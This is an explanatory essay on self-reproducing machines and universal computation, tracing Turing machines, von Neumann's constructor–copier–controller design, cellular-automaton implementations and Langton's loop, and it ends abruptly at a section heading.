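# Can robots design other robots? Universal computation, self-reproducing machines and what would follow

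## What the question asks: copying, building and designing

A self-reproducing machine makes other machines of its own kind. The mathematical theory of such machines dates from the late 1940s, when the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann worked out how an artificial machine could make another like itself, and how its descendants could become more capable than it was. He built on a theory of computation that the British mathematician Alan Turing had published in the 1930s, especially Turing's universal computer, a single machine that can do the work of any other computing machine when given that machine's instructions. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines in the mid-twentieth century, von Neumann hoped that self-reproduction and evolution would produce machines complex enough to solve difficult scientific and engineering problems.

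People use the word "design" loosely for activities that need quite different machinery. Whether a robot needs a universal computer to design other robots and redesign itself, and whether having one is enough, depends a good deal on which activity we mean.

Kanchwala (2026) reported in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that UBTECH had begun production at a plant in Liuzhou, China, where "robots build robots". The robots there help with manufacturing, testing and storage, while digital systems from Siemens manage production. All of this work follows an existing design, and a plant of this kind could make robots for years without any of its machines changing that design.

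### Three activities

Copying means making another of the same kind. A photocopier reproduces the marks on a page regardless of what they mean, so it works equally well on a poem, a tax form or a photocopier's wiring diagram. Copying the wiring diagram produces another diagram, not another photocopier. Some physical objects do multiply their own structure, without any instructions. A growing crystal, for example, extends the same arrangement of atoms layer by layer. Von Neumann considered this a trivial kind of self-reproduction. He wanted machines that could also pass on changes, so that an altered parent would have altered offspring.

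Building means making a thing from a description, which is the stored instructions for making it. A 3D printer can make a cup from one file and a bracket from another without any change to the printer itself. Unlike a copier of objects, it doesn't need an existing cup to work from, and it prints a cup with a hole in the bottom as faithfully as a sound one. The extreme case is von Neumann's universal constructor, which can build any machine in a stated class when given that machine's description.

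Designing means producing a new description that meets a goal. An engineer who needs a bracket that holds twenty kilograms and weighs less than a hundred grams proposes shapes, rejects the ones that fail, and ends with a drawing. Designing therefore involves both generating candidates and judging them. A random change to a drawing produces a new description, but it counts as design only if the machine or a process around it then selects for the goal.

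An engineer who designs a bracket produces a drawing, and someone else can make the bracket from it. A computer could therefore design robots even if it had no arms to build them with. A robot could also build other robots without being able to design anything. Von Neumann's plan for a self-reproducing machine has one unit that builds and another that copies, and neither of them designs.

Self-redesign is a special case in which a machine produces a changed description of itself, and then either the machine runs that description or someone or something builds a successor from it. Running changed software may take seconds, but a change to the machine's body exists only as a description until a builder carries it out.

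### Turing machines

A description is text, or something that one can write as text. Turing developed the theory of what machines can do with text. Its basic object is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite set of rules and an unlimited tape that it can read and write.

Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, With an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, divided the tape into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. The machine scans one square at a time and is always in one of a finite number of internal states, which are settings, like the positions of a dial. The current state and the scanned symbol together determine which symbol the machine prints, whether it then moves one square to the left or to the right, and which state it goes into, which can be the same one. Each rule covers one combination of state and symbol, and the full list of rules defines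 the machine.

Two rules are enough for an example. The machine below is a trimmed version of one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*.

| State | Scanned square | Print | Move | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blank | 0 | right | 2 |
| 2 | blank | 1 | right | 1 |

On a blank tape, starting in state 1, the machine prints 0, moves right and goes into state 2. The next square is blank too, so the second rule applies: the machine prints 1, moves right and returns to state 1. The tape now holds 01, after the next step 010, and so on forever. (Turing's own version had four states, because he left every second square free for rough notes.)

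A machine with a slightly longer list of rules can add two whole numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives an example of this, with four working states. It represents a number n as a row of n + 1 strokes, so 3 and 4 go onto the tape as rows of four and five strokes with a gap between them. The machine erases the first stroke, fills the gap with a stroke, returns to the left end and erases another. Eight strokes remain, which represent 7. The rules deal only with strokes and gaps, and the arithmetic comes from the way people read the tape.

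Turing arrived at this kind of machine by considering a person who calculates on squared paper. Such a person can distinguish a limited number of symbols, take in only a few squares at a glance, and have a limited number of states of mind. Turing argued that a machine of this kind could carry out any calculation such a person could. Most computer scientists now accept the Church–Turing thesis, which says that for any computable problem there is a Turing machine that computes it.

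If the Church-Turing thesis is true, and an engineer designs a bracket or a robot by following steps that someone could in principle spell out, then some Turing machine can do the same. The second assumption is more doubtful, and even if it is correct, we can't tell from it which machine can do it.

### What "universal" adds

The two-rule machine can only print 0101…, and the adding machine can only add. If all machines were like these, every new task would need a new machine. Turing removed that need by writing a machine's rules as text that another machine could read.

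In Turing's code, the letter D followed by one or more As stands for a state, with one A for state 1 and two for state 2. D followed by zero or more Cs stands for a symbol, with no C for a blank, one for 0 and two for 1. R stands for a move to the right. The first rule of the two-rule machine becomes DADDCRDAA, and the complete machine becomes DADDCRDAA;DAADDCCRDA; with a semicolon after each rule. Turing then replaced each character with a digit, which turns the machine's description into the whole number 313325311731133225317.

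A universal computer is a machine that can carry out the work of any Turing machine when given that machine's description. In Turing's construction the description stands at the beginning of the tape. Further along, the universal machine keeps a running record of the machine it is imitating: the contents of that machine's tape, its state, and the square it is scanning. To move the record on by one step, the universal machine

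1. marks the current state and scanned symbol in the latest record;
2. compares that pair with the opening of each rule in the description until it finds a match;
3. copies out a new record, with the changes that the matching rule prescribes;
4. goes back to the beginning.

The whole procedure needs only a few operations on strings of symbols (finding, comparing, copying and erasing), and Turing showed how to build each one from ordinary rules.

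A universal computer is itself a Turing machine with a fixed list of rules, so universality adds no new kind of step. Any single computation it performs could be done by some other Turing machine, but a universal computer can do them all, given the right programs. Turing (1950) concluded in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that, speed aside, nobody has to design a new machine for each new computing task, because one digital computer can do every such task if suitably programmed for each.

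Universal computation seemed relevant to machines that make machines because a universal computer treats a machine's description as ordinary text, which it can store, compare, copy and alter. If some Turing machine can turn a goal into a robot design, a universal computer can do so too, once somebody supplies that machine's description. But this universality covers only computation. A universal computer running the description of an adding machine produces real sums, but given the description of a robot arm, it can at most calculate how the arm would move, not produce the arm itself.

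### Cellular automata

Many of the theorems in this field are about cellular automata, which researchers use as a simplified physical world, intermediate between a Turing machine's tape and a physical robot. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a finite number of states. Time moves in steps, and every cell follows the same rule, under which its next state depends only on the present states of the cells near it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cellular Automata* gives the example of a row of students. A student wears a hat in the next class if exactly one of the two students alongside is wearing one in this class. Suppose only the middle student wears a hat in the first class. In the second class, only the two students beside the middle one wear hats. In the third, there are two hats, each two seats from the middle, and in the fourth there are four. This simple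 rule goes on to produce quite an intricate pattern.

A machine in such a world is a pattern of cells, and it builds by turning nearby blank cells into another pattern. At the suggestion of his colleague Stanislaw Ulam, von Neumann worked with a two-dimensional grid whose cells had 29 possible states, and designed a pattern in it that could reproduce itself. The same grid also supports universal computation. Later work showed that much simpler worlds do too, including the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, from 1970, and Rule 110, a single row of cells that are either on or off. Matthew Cook proved the result for Rule 110.

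Theorists like these worlds because the rule is the entire physics, so they can prove or refute a claim about what a machine can build. For real robots, the same claim would depend on motors, alloys and suppliers. But in these worlds cells never run out of power, and parts never have to come from anywhere. *From Idea to Reality* lists fuel, energy and self-maintenance among the problems missing from von Neumann's design. A proof about a grid applies to real robots only to the extent that those omissions don't matter.

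### Real robots have finite memory

No robot has an unlimited tape, so strictly speaking no robot contains a universal computer. Turing noted in 1950 that most actual computers have only a finite store. He treated the unlimited store as a theoretical idealisation, because a computer uses only a finite part of its store at any one time and one can imagine adding more whenever the work requires it.

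His example of a real machine was the computer then running at Manchester, which could store about 165,000 binary digits. It could therefore be in about 2^165,000 different states, a number some fifty thousand digits long. He compared it with a wheel that clicks round through three positions. Both machines have a finite number of states, so neither is universal on the strict definition. Putting them in the same class is not much help to anyone who wants to know what the computer can do, which is a good reason to keep the idealisation while remembering that a real machine's storage is finite.

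Up to the limit of its memory, an ordinary processor already meets the definition. It can read and write numbered positions in memory and choose its next instruction according to what it finds in one of them. A short program can therefore follow the four steps above for any Turing machine whose description fits in memory, until the imitated tape no longer fits. One gigabyte, which is less than a phone has, holds eight billion binary digits, nearly fifty thousand times as many as the Manchester store. The two-rule machine could write about that many digits of 0101… before the tape ran out.

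Time is idealised as well. A problem counts as computable if some Turing machine eventually solves it, however long that takes, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some computable functions might need more memory than could be built from all the atoms in the universe. Proving that a problem is computable therefore doesn't show that a robot could solve it with the memory and time available. But if no Turing machine can solve a problem in general, no robot's computer can either.

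A modern robot's computer is therefore universal, except that its memory is finite. The same is true of the cheap controllers in many household appliances, and those appliances do not design other appliances. If robots have trouble designing robots, the cause must be the program, the judging of candidate designs, or the physical work of making and assembling parts.

### What remains to be asked

The opening question can be split into several with separate answers. One is whether universal computation is needed at all. Crystals copy themselves without it, and a machine that makes only one product might need much less than a universal computer.

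Another question is whether universal computation is enough for self-replication. The mathematics is still developing, but *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) proves that some cellular automata can host a universal computer yet cannot support any self-replicating pattern. Even where copying is possible, a machine needs a description of itself and a way to tell better versions from worse ones to improve its own design.

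People have long suspected that a machine can make only machines simpler than itself. If so, each machine in a line that designed its own successors would be simpler than the last, and human engineers would have to keep stepping in. If not, we need to explain what "more capable" means and where the extra capability comes from.

How far machines have got is a question of evidence more than proof. Programs already design robot bodies, and robots already work in robot factories, but these are mostly separate achievements. We can try to measure how far they are from a machine that both designs and builds other robots. The last questions are how much faster machines would develop if they came to design and build their successors, and who or what would decide the direction of that development.

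## Von Neumann's machine that builds any machine from a description

Von Neumann developed his self-reproducing machine in stages between 1948 and 1953. He first outlined it in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, a lecture in Pasadena on 20 September 1948, and gave a fuller account at the University of Illinois in December 1949. In September 1952 he began a manuscript in which he moved the machine onto a grid of cells. He worked on it well into 1953 but never finished it. After von Neumann's death, the philosopher and computer designer Arthur Burks completed the grid design and published it with the Illinois lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann and Burks, 1966).

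### A machine in a lake of parts

In the early versions, the machine floats on a lake with an unlimited supply of loose parts drifting around it. About a dozen kinds of part are enough. In talks in June 1948, von Neumann described eight. Four of them pass on, combine, block or produce signals. The other four are a girder, a muscle that shrinks to nothing when it receives a signal, a part that welds and a part that cuts. To join two girders, one muscle pulls their ends together while another pulls the welder up to the joint. The welder fires, and the muscles return to their full length.

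How much a theory of self-reproduction must explain depends on the parts it starts with. If the parts were whole organisms, there would be nothing to explain, and if they were single atoms, chemical details would overwhelm the theory. Von Neumann chose parts in between and admitted that he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", perhaps the more important half. His theory covers how to organise parts into a machine that reproduces, but not where the parts themselves, such as a working muscle, come from.

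The tape is made of the same parts as the machine. It is a zigzag chain of girders, in which a joint with an extra girder sticking out stands for 1 and a bare joint stands for 0. A machine that can weld and cut girders can therefore write a tape. *From Idea to Reality* compares the arrangement to a Lego kit whose instruction manual is built from Lego.

### Constructor, copier and controller

The machine has three units. Unit A is the universal constructor, which builds machines from their descriptions. Unit B copies tapes. Unit C, the controller, switches A and B on and off in the right order, attaches the copied tape to the new machine, and separates both from the original machine.

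Von Neumann considered a machine tool that would need no description. It would examine any object, list its parts and connections, and then build another. He thought it simpler to start from a description on tape. A machine's parts connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the tool has already recorded, whereas a tape is a single line that a copier can follow from end to end. In the later manuscript he gave a more basic reason. To examine a part, the copier has to send it a signal and see how it responds, and in a working machine that signal may set off other parts and change the machine. A tape is passive, so B can read it without changing it.

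In *Construction Theory, Self-Replication, and the Halting Problem*, Sayama writes the design as a set of formulas. X is any machine that A can build, I(X) is the tape that describes X, and the arrow means "turns into, given enough loose parts".

```
A + I(X)  →  A + I(X) + X
B + I(X)  →  B + I(X) + I(X)

(A + B + C) + I(X)  →  [(A + B + C) + I(X)]  +  [X + I(X)]
```

The first line is building and the second is copying. The third combines them: the machine turns out X with a tape attached, and still has its own tape at the end. So far nothing has reproduced itself. A alone produces machines without tapes, B alone produces only tapes, and C can't make anything. But X can be any machine in A's range, so let X be A + B + C:

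```
(A + B + C) + I(A + B + C)  →  two copies of [(A + B + C) + I(A + B + C)]
```

One full cycle goes like this.

1. At the start there is one machine and one tape, which describes A + B + C.
2. C gives the tape to A. A reads it, collects parts from the lake and assembles a second A + B + C. There are now two machines and one tape, and the new machine has nothing to work from.
3. C gives the same tape to B, which makes a second one. There are now two machines and two tapes.
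4. C attaches the second tape to the new machine and releases them. The new machine can begin at step 1.

This is the order in the 1948 lecture. In the Illinois lectures B goes first, and both units use up the tapes they read. B turns one tape into two, and A then destroys one of them as it builds. The remaining tape goes to the offspring, which leaves the parent with none. Burks pointed out in an editorial note that if B made three tapes instead of two, parent and offspring would each end up with one.

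Sayama adds the condition that A + B + C must itself be among the machines that A can build. A constructor that contains muscles but can assemble only girders could build many machines, but not itself. Even a "universal" constructor may fail this condition, because it is universal only for a stated class of machines, which may not include the constructor itself.

### A description of the description

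An obvious objection to a machine that carries its own plan is that the plan could never be complete. Because the plan is part of the machine, it would have to include a plan of itself, which would have to include a plan of that plan, and so on without end.

Von Neumann calculated how much tape a description needs in his grid version. For a machine that fills a rectangle α cells wide and β cells high, the description has to give the state of each of the αβ cells, plus six numbers for the machine's position and dimensions. With commas between the numbers and a full stop at the end, it takes at least 2αβ + 12 cells of tape. A 10-by-10 machine has 100 cells and needs at least 212 cells of tape, so the tape can't fit inside the machine. If we count the tape as part of the machine, the total is at least 312 cells, which take at least 636 cells of tape to describe. Enlarging the machine to hold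 its tape always requires a still longer tape.

Von Neumann avoided this problem by leaving the tape out of the description. I(A + B + C) describes only the three units. The offspring also needs a tape, but A doesn't have to build it from instructions, because B can copy the parent's. In the example, the parent only has to build 100 cells from the description and then copy 212 cells of tape mark by mark.

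The machine therefore uses the tape twice. A decodes the marks as instructions, while B copies them without interpreting them, as a photocopier would. B has a fixed size, yet it can copy a tape of any length. Von Neumann regarded this copying as the essential step in getting around the rule that a machine must be larger and more elaborate than anything it makes. Programs that print their own text rely on the same double use.

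Von Neumann argued that the definition isn't circular, even though C's task is to get X built and supplied with a tape, and X turns out to contain C. The definitions of A, B and C hold for any X at all, and he had completed them before he chose a particular X. The 1948 lecture makes the same point about the order of events, in which A + B + C exists first, then somebody writes its description, and then the description goes into the machine. Inserting the tape doesn't alter the three units, so the description remains correct.

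### Adding a device D

A machine that made only copies of itself would not be of much use. Von Neumann's design leaves room for any other device, which he called D, as long as A can build it. D might be a calculator or a drill. The only change is to the tape:

```
(A + B + C) + I(A + B + C + D)  →  (A + B + C + D) + I(A + B + C + D)
```

The first parent has no D, but every later generation has one, because each machine passes on the longer tape. In the 1948 version, the extra device is a separate by-product, which von Neumann compared to an enzyme that a gene causes to be made.

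He then asked what happens if one element changes at random. If the change is in the body of A, B or C, the machine will usually fail to reproduce properly. For example, C may no longer start A at the right moment. If the change is in the part of the tape that describes A, B or C, the parent still works, but it builds a faulty offspring that is probably sterile.

If the change is in the part of the tape that describes D, the offspring has a different device, D′, and reproduces normally. It also passes D′ on, because B copies the altered tape exactly. Damage to D itself would not be inherited, because the offspring's D is built from the tape. Von Neumann found this inheritance of changes lacking in crystals, and it is the basis of his hope that descendants could outgrow their ancestors.

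Living cells turned out to have a similar arrangement. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) matches the tape with DNA. It matches A with the ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, B with the enzyme DNA polymerase, which copies DNA, and C with the molecules that switch genes on and off. Cells use DNA both as instructions and as text to copy. Von Neumann described his version about five years before James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA. He also noted that a natural gene probably contains only cues for what to build, whereas his tape specifies the product completely.

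### The machine on a grid

The lake was hard to describe in exact mathematics. Burks (1969), in *Von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Automata*, explains that precise rules for drifting, catching and welding would have been complicated without adding anything about organisation or control. In von Neumann's grid, nothing moves and cells only change state. Each cell's neighbours are the four cells that share a side with it.

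Von Neumann's 29 states fall into five groups.

| Kind of cell | States | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1 | Serves as empty space and raw material |
| Ordinary transmission | 8 | Carries a pulse in one of four directions |
| Special transmission | 8 | Also carries a pulse, and can erase ordinary transmission and confluent cells |
| Confluent | 4 | Joins lines, splits them and delays pulses |
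| Sensitised | 8 | Appears briefly while a blank cell is turning into one of the others |

The transmission cells act as wires. Each kind has eight states because a cell can point in four directions and be either quiet or carrying a pulse. A confluent cell passes on a pulse only if every line running into it delivers one at the same time. These few components are enough for all the logic of a computer.

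The same pulses also build components. When a short train of them reaches a blank cell, the cell passes through sensitised states and, depending on the pattern of the train, becomes one of nine components: a transmission cell of either kind pointing in any of the four directions, or a confluent cell. A special pulse turns an ordinary transmission cell or a confluent cell back into a blank, and an ordinary pulse does the same to a special transmission cell.

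The constructor builds at a distance with an arm, a pair of parallel transmission lines that it can lengthen or shorten. In Burks's account, the tape gives the position of the building site, its width and height, and then the state of every cell in it. The constructor extends its arm to the top of the site and across it. As the arm draws back, it leaves two rows of finished cells. The arm then moves down two rows and repeats this until the site is full. Finally, the constructor sends a starting pulse into a corner of the new machine and withdraws its arm.

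The new machine has to stay quiet until that pulse arrives, because a half-built machine that started to work would interfere with its own construction. So this constructor can build exactly those machines that are quiet until something starts them. There are patterns on the grid that no machine can build. Burks's example is a certain sensitised cell surrounded by quiet confluent cells. Confluent cells can't construct anything, so this pattern can exist only if it is there from the start. The constructor itself is quiet before its starting pulse, so it belongs to the class of machines it can build, and Sayama's condition holds.

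### What people have actually run

Von Neumann's machine stayed on paper for about forty years. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a 1955 estimate put the machine and its tape at about 200,000 cells, and simulating the machine as it made one copy of itself would have needed at least twice that many. No computer of the time could run such a simulation.

The British computer scientist Edgar Codd looked for a simpler world. He reportedly bet a fellow student a beer that he could get the same results with far fewer states, and in 1968 he published a design with eight. The rule of Codd's world takes 25,056 bits to write down, compared with 167,772,160 for a 32-state relative of von Neumann's, according to *Fully self-directed replication* (2018) on the blog cp4space.

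The machine for Codd's simpler rule is much larger, though. Codd never built it, but Hutton (2010) did, in *Codd's Self-Replicating Computer*, after correcting some minor errors in the design. It has 284 million cells, with a body 22,254 cells wide and 55,601 high and a tape 208 million cells long. Hutton's desktop computer ran it at 50 million steps a second, and at that speed he expected one reproduction to take at least 1,000 years. Hutton (2011), in *brains versus the exponential*, calculated that if computers kept doubling in speed every 18 months, the best plan was to wait until 2023, when the job would take only two years. Codd's particular design was more of an obstacle than the eight states, since John Devore later got a self-reproducing machine in a similar world down to 94,794 cells.

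Umberto Pesavento, an Italian high-school student working with the physicist Renato Nobili, implemented the first working universal constructor. They added three states to von Neumann's 29 so that two signals could cross without mixing, which made the machine much smaller. *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* (1995) describes a demonstration that ran for 449,127 steps. The constructor went through its tape several times to locate where the new tape would go, measure the old tape's length, copy the tape, and then build and start the machine it described.

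In this run, the constructor uses the tape in two ways. When copying, it reads the tape one bit at a time. For a 1 the arm writes a mark and steps back, and for a 0 it only steps back. When building, it reads the bits in groups of five, each of which stands for a kind of cell or a movement of the arm. The group 11011 switches the constructor to its next phase. Measuring and copying the tape took about 280,000 steps, and building and starting the new machine took about 127,000.

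Here the constructor built from a tape but did not reproduce itself. To do that, it needs a much longer tape that describes the constructor. The body has 6,329 cells and its tape has 145,315. Signals have to travel out along the tape and back for every mark, so marks farther along take longer to read. Freitas and Merkle report that Hutton once left the full version running for a week. It slowed from thousands of steps a second to one step every five seconds, and it hadn't got halfway down the tape. Pesavento also couldn't simulate the universal computer that von Neumann had planned to include.

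Complete reproduction became practical with Golly, a free program for running cellular automata. Golly uses a method called hashlife, which stores the outcomes of patterns it has already computed and reuses them when the patterns recur. The 1995 machine needs about 63 billion steps to reproduce, which an ordinary desktop computer can now run in minutes. Golly's documentation also lists a complete self-reproducing machine in von Neumann's original 29-state world. Later designers also shortened the tape. The blog cp4space reports a reduction, made with William Buckley, from over 100,000 binary digits to 8,920 three-valued ones.

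So the design works, at least in worlds where blank cells are always available and nothing wears out. It is less clear how much of the design is necessary. Burks and the computer scientist Christopher Langton, for instance, disagreed about whether such a machine should also have to be a computer.

### Where the tape comes from

Von Neumann, Codd, Pesavento and the others designed these machines, and they or their software encoded each design as marks on the machine's first tape. If the tape contains a design mistake, A builds the flawed machine and B copies the mistake for the next generation. C controls when A builds and when B copies, but it never compares two descriptions or checks whether the new machine does what it was meant to do.

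Von Neumann said in 1948 that it was not surprising that A could build something larger and more complicated than itself, because the product's size and complexity are already present in the tape, which is presumably larger still.

The machine also cannot tell whether a random change to its tape is an improvement. In the unfinished manuscript, von Neumann suggested adding a device that would rewrite parts of the tape in response to the machine's experience. He thought this was a step in the right direction but would need much more analysis to be useful. The device would have to determine which changes were worth making, and he left no design for it.

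## Does a self-reproducing machine need a universal computer?

Von Neumann planned to put a universal computer inside his self-reproducing machine, and later writers have often treated this as a requirement. Tempesti (1995), in *A New Self-Reproducing Cellular Automaton Capable of Construction and Computation*, wrote that von Neumann concluded from his research that a self-reproducing machine should be capable of universal computation. Freitas and Merkle list universal computation among conditions that are together sufficient for self-reproduction, but their reason for including it is that a replicating machine must read instructions to carry out complex computations. According to Pesavento, however, who had to make a constructor work, von Neumann showed that a Turing machine could exist in the grid and also pointed out that the constructor didn't need one.

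### Burks's test

The best reason for requiring a universal computer is that it excludes trivial cases. Burks gives the example of a grid whose cells are either on or off, in which a cell comes on whenever any of its neighbours is on. A single "on" cell then reproduces itself in all its neighbours, and they do the same in theirs. This meets any literal definition of self-reproduction, but the grid's rule alone causes the copying, and there is no machine to study.

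Burks concluded that a self-reproducing machine must have some minimum complexity. He said there were several ways to formulate the minimum, and chose to require that the machine "also be a Turing machine". He evidently meant a universal one, because he then showed that von Neumann's grid could meet the requirement with a universal computer. He attached the computer to the universal constructor as an extra device, like von Neumann's D.

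The test does exclude the spreading cell, which can't compute anything. But the test is a definition, and copying depends little on meeting it, since Burks's constructor reproduces itself before he attaches the computer.

Some trivial cases also pass Burks's test. In 1973 the computer scientist Gabor Herman published a construction that combines universal computation with trivial copying. A universal Turing machine has a fixed list of rules and a finite number of internal states, so if the cells of a grid have enough states, the entire machine apart from its tape fits into one cell. Another rule can make this cell spread into blank cells beside it, as the "on" cell did. The cell then computes universally and reproduces, so it passes the test, but its reproduction is as trivial as the "on" cell's because the computing contributes nothing to the copying.

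Von Neumann excluded crystals and the like by requiring that a machine be able to pass on changes, a requirement that makes no mention of a computer. Taylor argues in *On Self-Reproduction and Evolvability* that much later research lost sight of this requirement. That research focused on how the work of copying is divided between a machine and the laws of its world, whereas von Neumann was interested in how many different forms a machine could take and still reproduce. The spreading cell also does badly on his requirement, because one cell has a fixed number of states and can pass on only a few variations, while a tape can be of any length.

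### Did von Neumann prove it?

Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google researcher who works on artificial life, has made a much stronger claim than Burks's. In an interview with Cashin-Garbutt (2025), *Could computation connect the origins of life and intelligence?*, he said von Neumann had shown that machine A, the constructor, is a Turing machine. He called this "a mathematical proof, that in order to replicate, you need to be a computer".

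Von Neumann asked, in Burks's wording, what kind of logical organisation is *sufficient* for a machine to reproduce itself. He answered by designing such a machine. His design proves that one kind of organisation works, but it doesn't rule out others. To prove that every replicator must be a computer, he would have had to start from an arbitrary replicator and show that it contained a computer.

A Turing machine is also not necessarily a general-purpose computer. The two-rule machine that prints 0101… is a Turing machine, for example. Burks calls the tape unit of the constructor "a kind of Turing machine" because it has a finite controller and a tape, but having these doesn't mean it can run arbitrary programs. In the interview, Agüera y Arcas goes on to say that anything with a machine A and a machine B that replicates through computation is a general-purpose computing device, but whether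 it is depends on what A and B do with the tape.

A more modest version of the claim is correct. In *Is Life a Form of Computation?*, an essay adapted from his book on intelligence, Agüera y Arcas writes that von Neumann showed reproduction "could be carried out by machines following coded instructions". By this account, following coded instructions is enough for reproduction, and a machine can do that with much less than a universal computer.

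### What it takes to follow a tape

A builder might respond to fifteen commands. Ten each place a different kind of part, four move the arm one step left, right, up or down, and one starts the finished machine. The controller needs one rule for each command. It reads a command from a tape, carries it out and goes on to the next, without keeping a record of what it has built or computing what should come next. A fixed, finite controller can therefore follow a tape of any length.

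A machine can build a universal computer without containing one. This builder makes a doorbell when given one tape and a universal computer when given another. The computer is far more complicated, but, as von Neumann noted, the complication is already on the tape, and the builder deals with it one part at a time. A player piano works the same way. Its mechanism can only strike the notes punched in its roll, so Liszt is no harder for it to play than a nursery rhyme.

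Pesavento's constructor, with its five-mark commands, is quite close to this imaginary builder. It holds the current command in five one-bit memory cells and tracks the phase with a counter.

Pesavento's machine can copy a tape of any length without storing the length in its controller. The constructor needs the length before it starts copying, and no fixed memory could hold every possible value, so the machine records it in the position of its arm. It extends the arm by one cell for each mark it reads. At the end of the tape, the arm has moved out by exactly the tape's length, and the machine can lay down the copy as the arm draws back.

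The constructor never calculates on the tape. It restores each mark as soon as it has read it, so the tape is in effect read-only. The adding machine and Turing's universal machine, by contrast, work by changing the marks on their tapes.

The other side can reply that von Neumann's constructor is already nearly a computer. Burks says that it "contains the essentials of a universal Turing machine", and the way it reads its tape shows why. To read a cell, it sends the sequence 10101 through it. If the cell already holds a mark, the whole sequence comes out at the other end. If the cell is blank, the first four digits turn it into a mark and only the final 1 comes out. Either way the cell ends up marked, so the constructor must be able to restore a cell that was blank. It therefore has a head that reads, writes and moves both ways along an extendable tape, using the same kind of arm that it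 builds with. To make it compute, a designer would mainly have to supply the rules.

This is a good argument that adding a computer to a constructor of von Neumann's kind takes little extra machinery. It doesn't show that the constructor uses one, and other replicators have no tape head.

Living cells are a similar case. In Agüera y Arcas's example of a cell's program, the ribosome adds the amino acid arginine to the protein when the next three letters of the genetic text are CGA. He considers DNA literally a program, and it is one in the sense that it contains coded instructions. But the ribosome works like the fifteen-command builder, except that its table has sixty-four three-letter words. It reads the text without writing on it. The chemistry of an entire cell could perhaps be made to compute anything, given enough memory, but the ribosome doesn't need that ability to add arginine.

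### Langton's loop

Von Neumann had asked what organisation is sufficient for self-reproduction. In *Self-Reproduction in Cellular Automata*, Langton (1984) asked what is necessary. Researchers had usually required universal construction in order to exclude trivial cases. Langton objected that this requirement would also exclude every living thing, because nobody had shown that any organism was capable of universal construction, and the first self-replicating molecules almost certainly weren't. Burks's test concerns universal computation instead, but it is no easier to believe that those molecules were universal computers.

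Langton proposed a less demanding test, then designed a pattern that passed it. The parent must direct the construction of its offspring, with some help from the laws of its world, and must use its stored information in von Neumann's two ways, as instructions and as text to copy.

The pattern is a square loop with a short arm at one corner. It occupies a grid whose cells can each be in one of eight states, fits into a rectangle of 10 by 15 cells, and has 86 cells that aren't blank. Its instructions are signals that circulate around the loop instead of being stored on a tape. Where the arm joins the loop, each signal splits into two copies. One continues around the loop, and the other runs down the arm and takes effect at the tip. The junction thus does the work of von Neumann's copier, and the tip does the work of his constructor.

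The program is eight signals long. Each of the first six makes the arm one cell longer, and the last two together turn it left.

1. The eight signals reach the tip of the arm, which grows by the length of one side and turns a corner.
2. The same signals come round again and build the next side. Each side takes about 35 steps.
3. After the fourth side, the arm runs into itself and closes, with a set of signals circulating inside the new loop.
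4. Signals collide at the join and produce two new ones. One travels back to the parent, removing the connection on its way, and starts a new arm at the parent's next corner. The other enters the offspring and starts an arm there.

After 151 steps there are two identical loops. Von Neumann's machine, in Pesavento's version, needs about 63 billion.

Langton spent much of his effort making the description short enough to fit in the loop. In Codd's world, on which Langton based his own, the signals that lengthen an arm by one cell take up six cells of path, so a loop could never have held the instructions for a loop of its own size. Making the loop square helped, because the instructions for one side and one corner can be used four times, but they still didn't fit. Langton therefore changed the rules of the world so that a single signal lengthened the arm and signals could travel closer together.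 In his words, this made the signals "individually more powerful, at the expense of making them collectively less general". They are good for making loops, but not for building the many other things that Codd's signals could.

If nothing interferes, the first loop produces four offspring, one on each side, but its immediate offspring have room for only two each. When another loop is in the way, a loop pulls back its arm and blocks its own path, and its instructions disappear one by one as they reach the blockage. Langton compared the resulting colony to a coral reef, with living loops around the edge and empty ones in the middle.

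One can object that Langton got his small machine by putting part of the work of copying into the rule for the grid's cells. Perrier, Sipper and Zahnd (1996), in *Toward a viable, self-reproducing universal computer*, adopted his test but thought the matter far from settled, since everything that happens on a grid ultimately follows from that rule. Later loops have made the line between significant and trivial self-reproduction harder to draw. James Reggia and colleagues got one down to five cells, and in 2001 Sipper and Reggia admitted in *Scientific American* that nobody had found a satisfactory way to tell the two kinds apart.

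No outcome of that dispute would support the claim that a self-reproducing machine needs a universal computer. Langton's loop stores, carries out and copies a description of itself using only a ring of signals and a junction.

### Copying from a template

Some replicators have no constructor. McMullin, Taylor and von Kamp, in *Who Needs Genomes?*, distinguish reproduction from a description, as in von Neumann's machine, from reproduction by template, which copies the parent itself. The template process has to recognise each component of the parent and put a matching one in the corresponding place. DNA and RNA replicate in this way.

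Ewaschuk and Turney (2005), in *Self-Replication and Self-Assembly for Manufacturing*, simulated small machines that float in a liquid and can join into chains. Each machine is one of four types and contains only a finite controller, which responds to its own state and the states of the machines bonded to it. The simulation starts with one chain, the seed. Loose machines attach along its length until they form a second chain beside it. Repulsive forces then push the two chains apart, and both collect more machines.

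When loose machines become scarce, the chains stop copying and fold up into polygons, which drift together and join into a mesh. The order of types in the seed determines the shape of the holes. A user can therefore get a different product by putting a different seed into the same liquid, without altering any of the machines. There is no universal computer anywhere in this process, and yet it replicates and manufactures something to order. (Physical replicators can be simpler still. Sipper and Reggia mention the plywood pieces that the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son Roger built in the 1950s, which showed a simple form of self-replication.)

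Template copying can also pass on changes. If one component of a strand changes and the process still recognises it, the next strand has the change as well. McMullin and colleagues count RNA and DNA replication as cases in which the number of possible inherited variants has no limit. This counts against the claim that anything able to evolve must be a computer, which Agüera y Arcas may have meant, since he was talking about machines that can pass on changes as well as copy themselves.

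A robot would be hard to make by this method. A strand is exposed along its whole length, but most of a robot's parts are inside it, and they move. Von Neumann's reasons for working from a passive description still hold for such machines.

### Loops that carry a program

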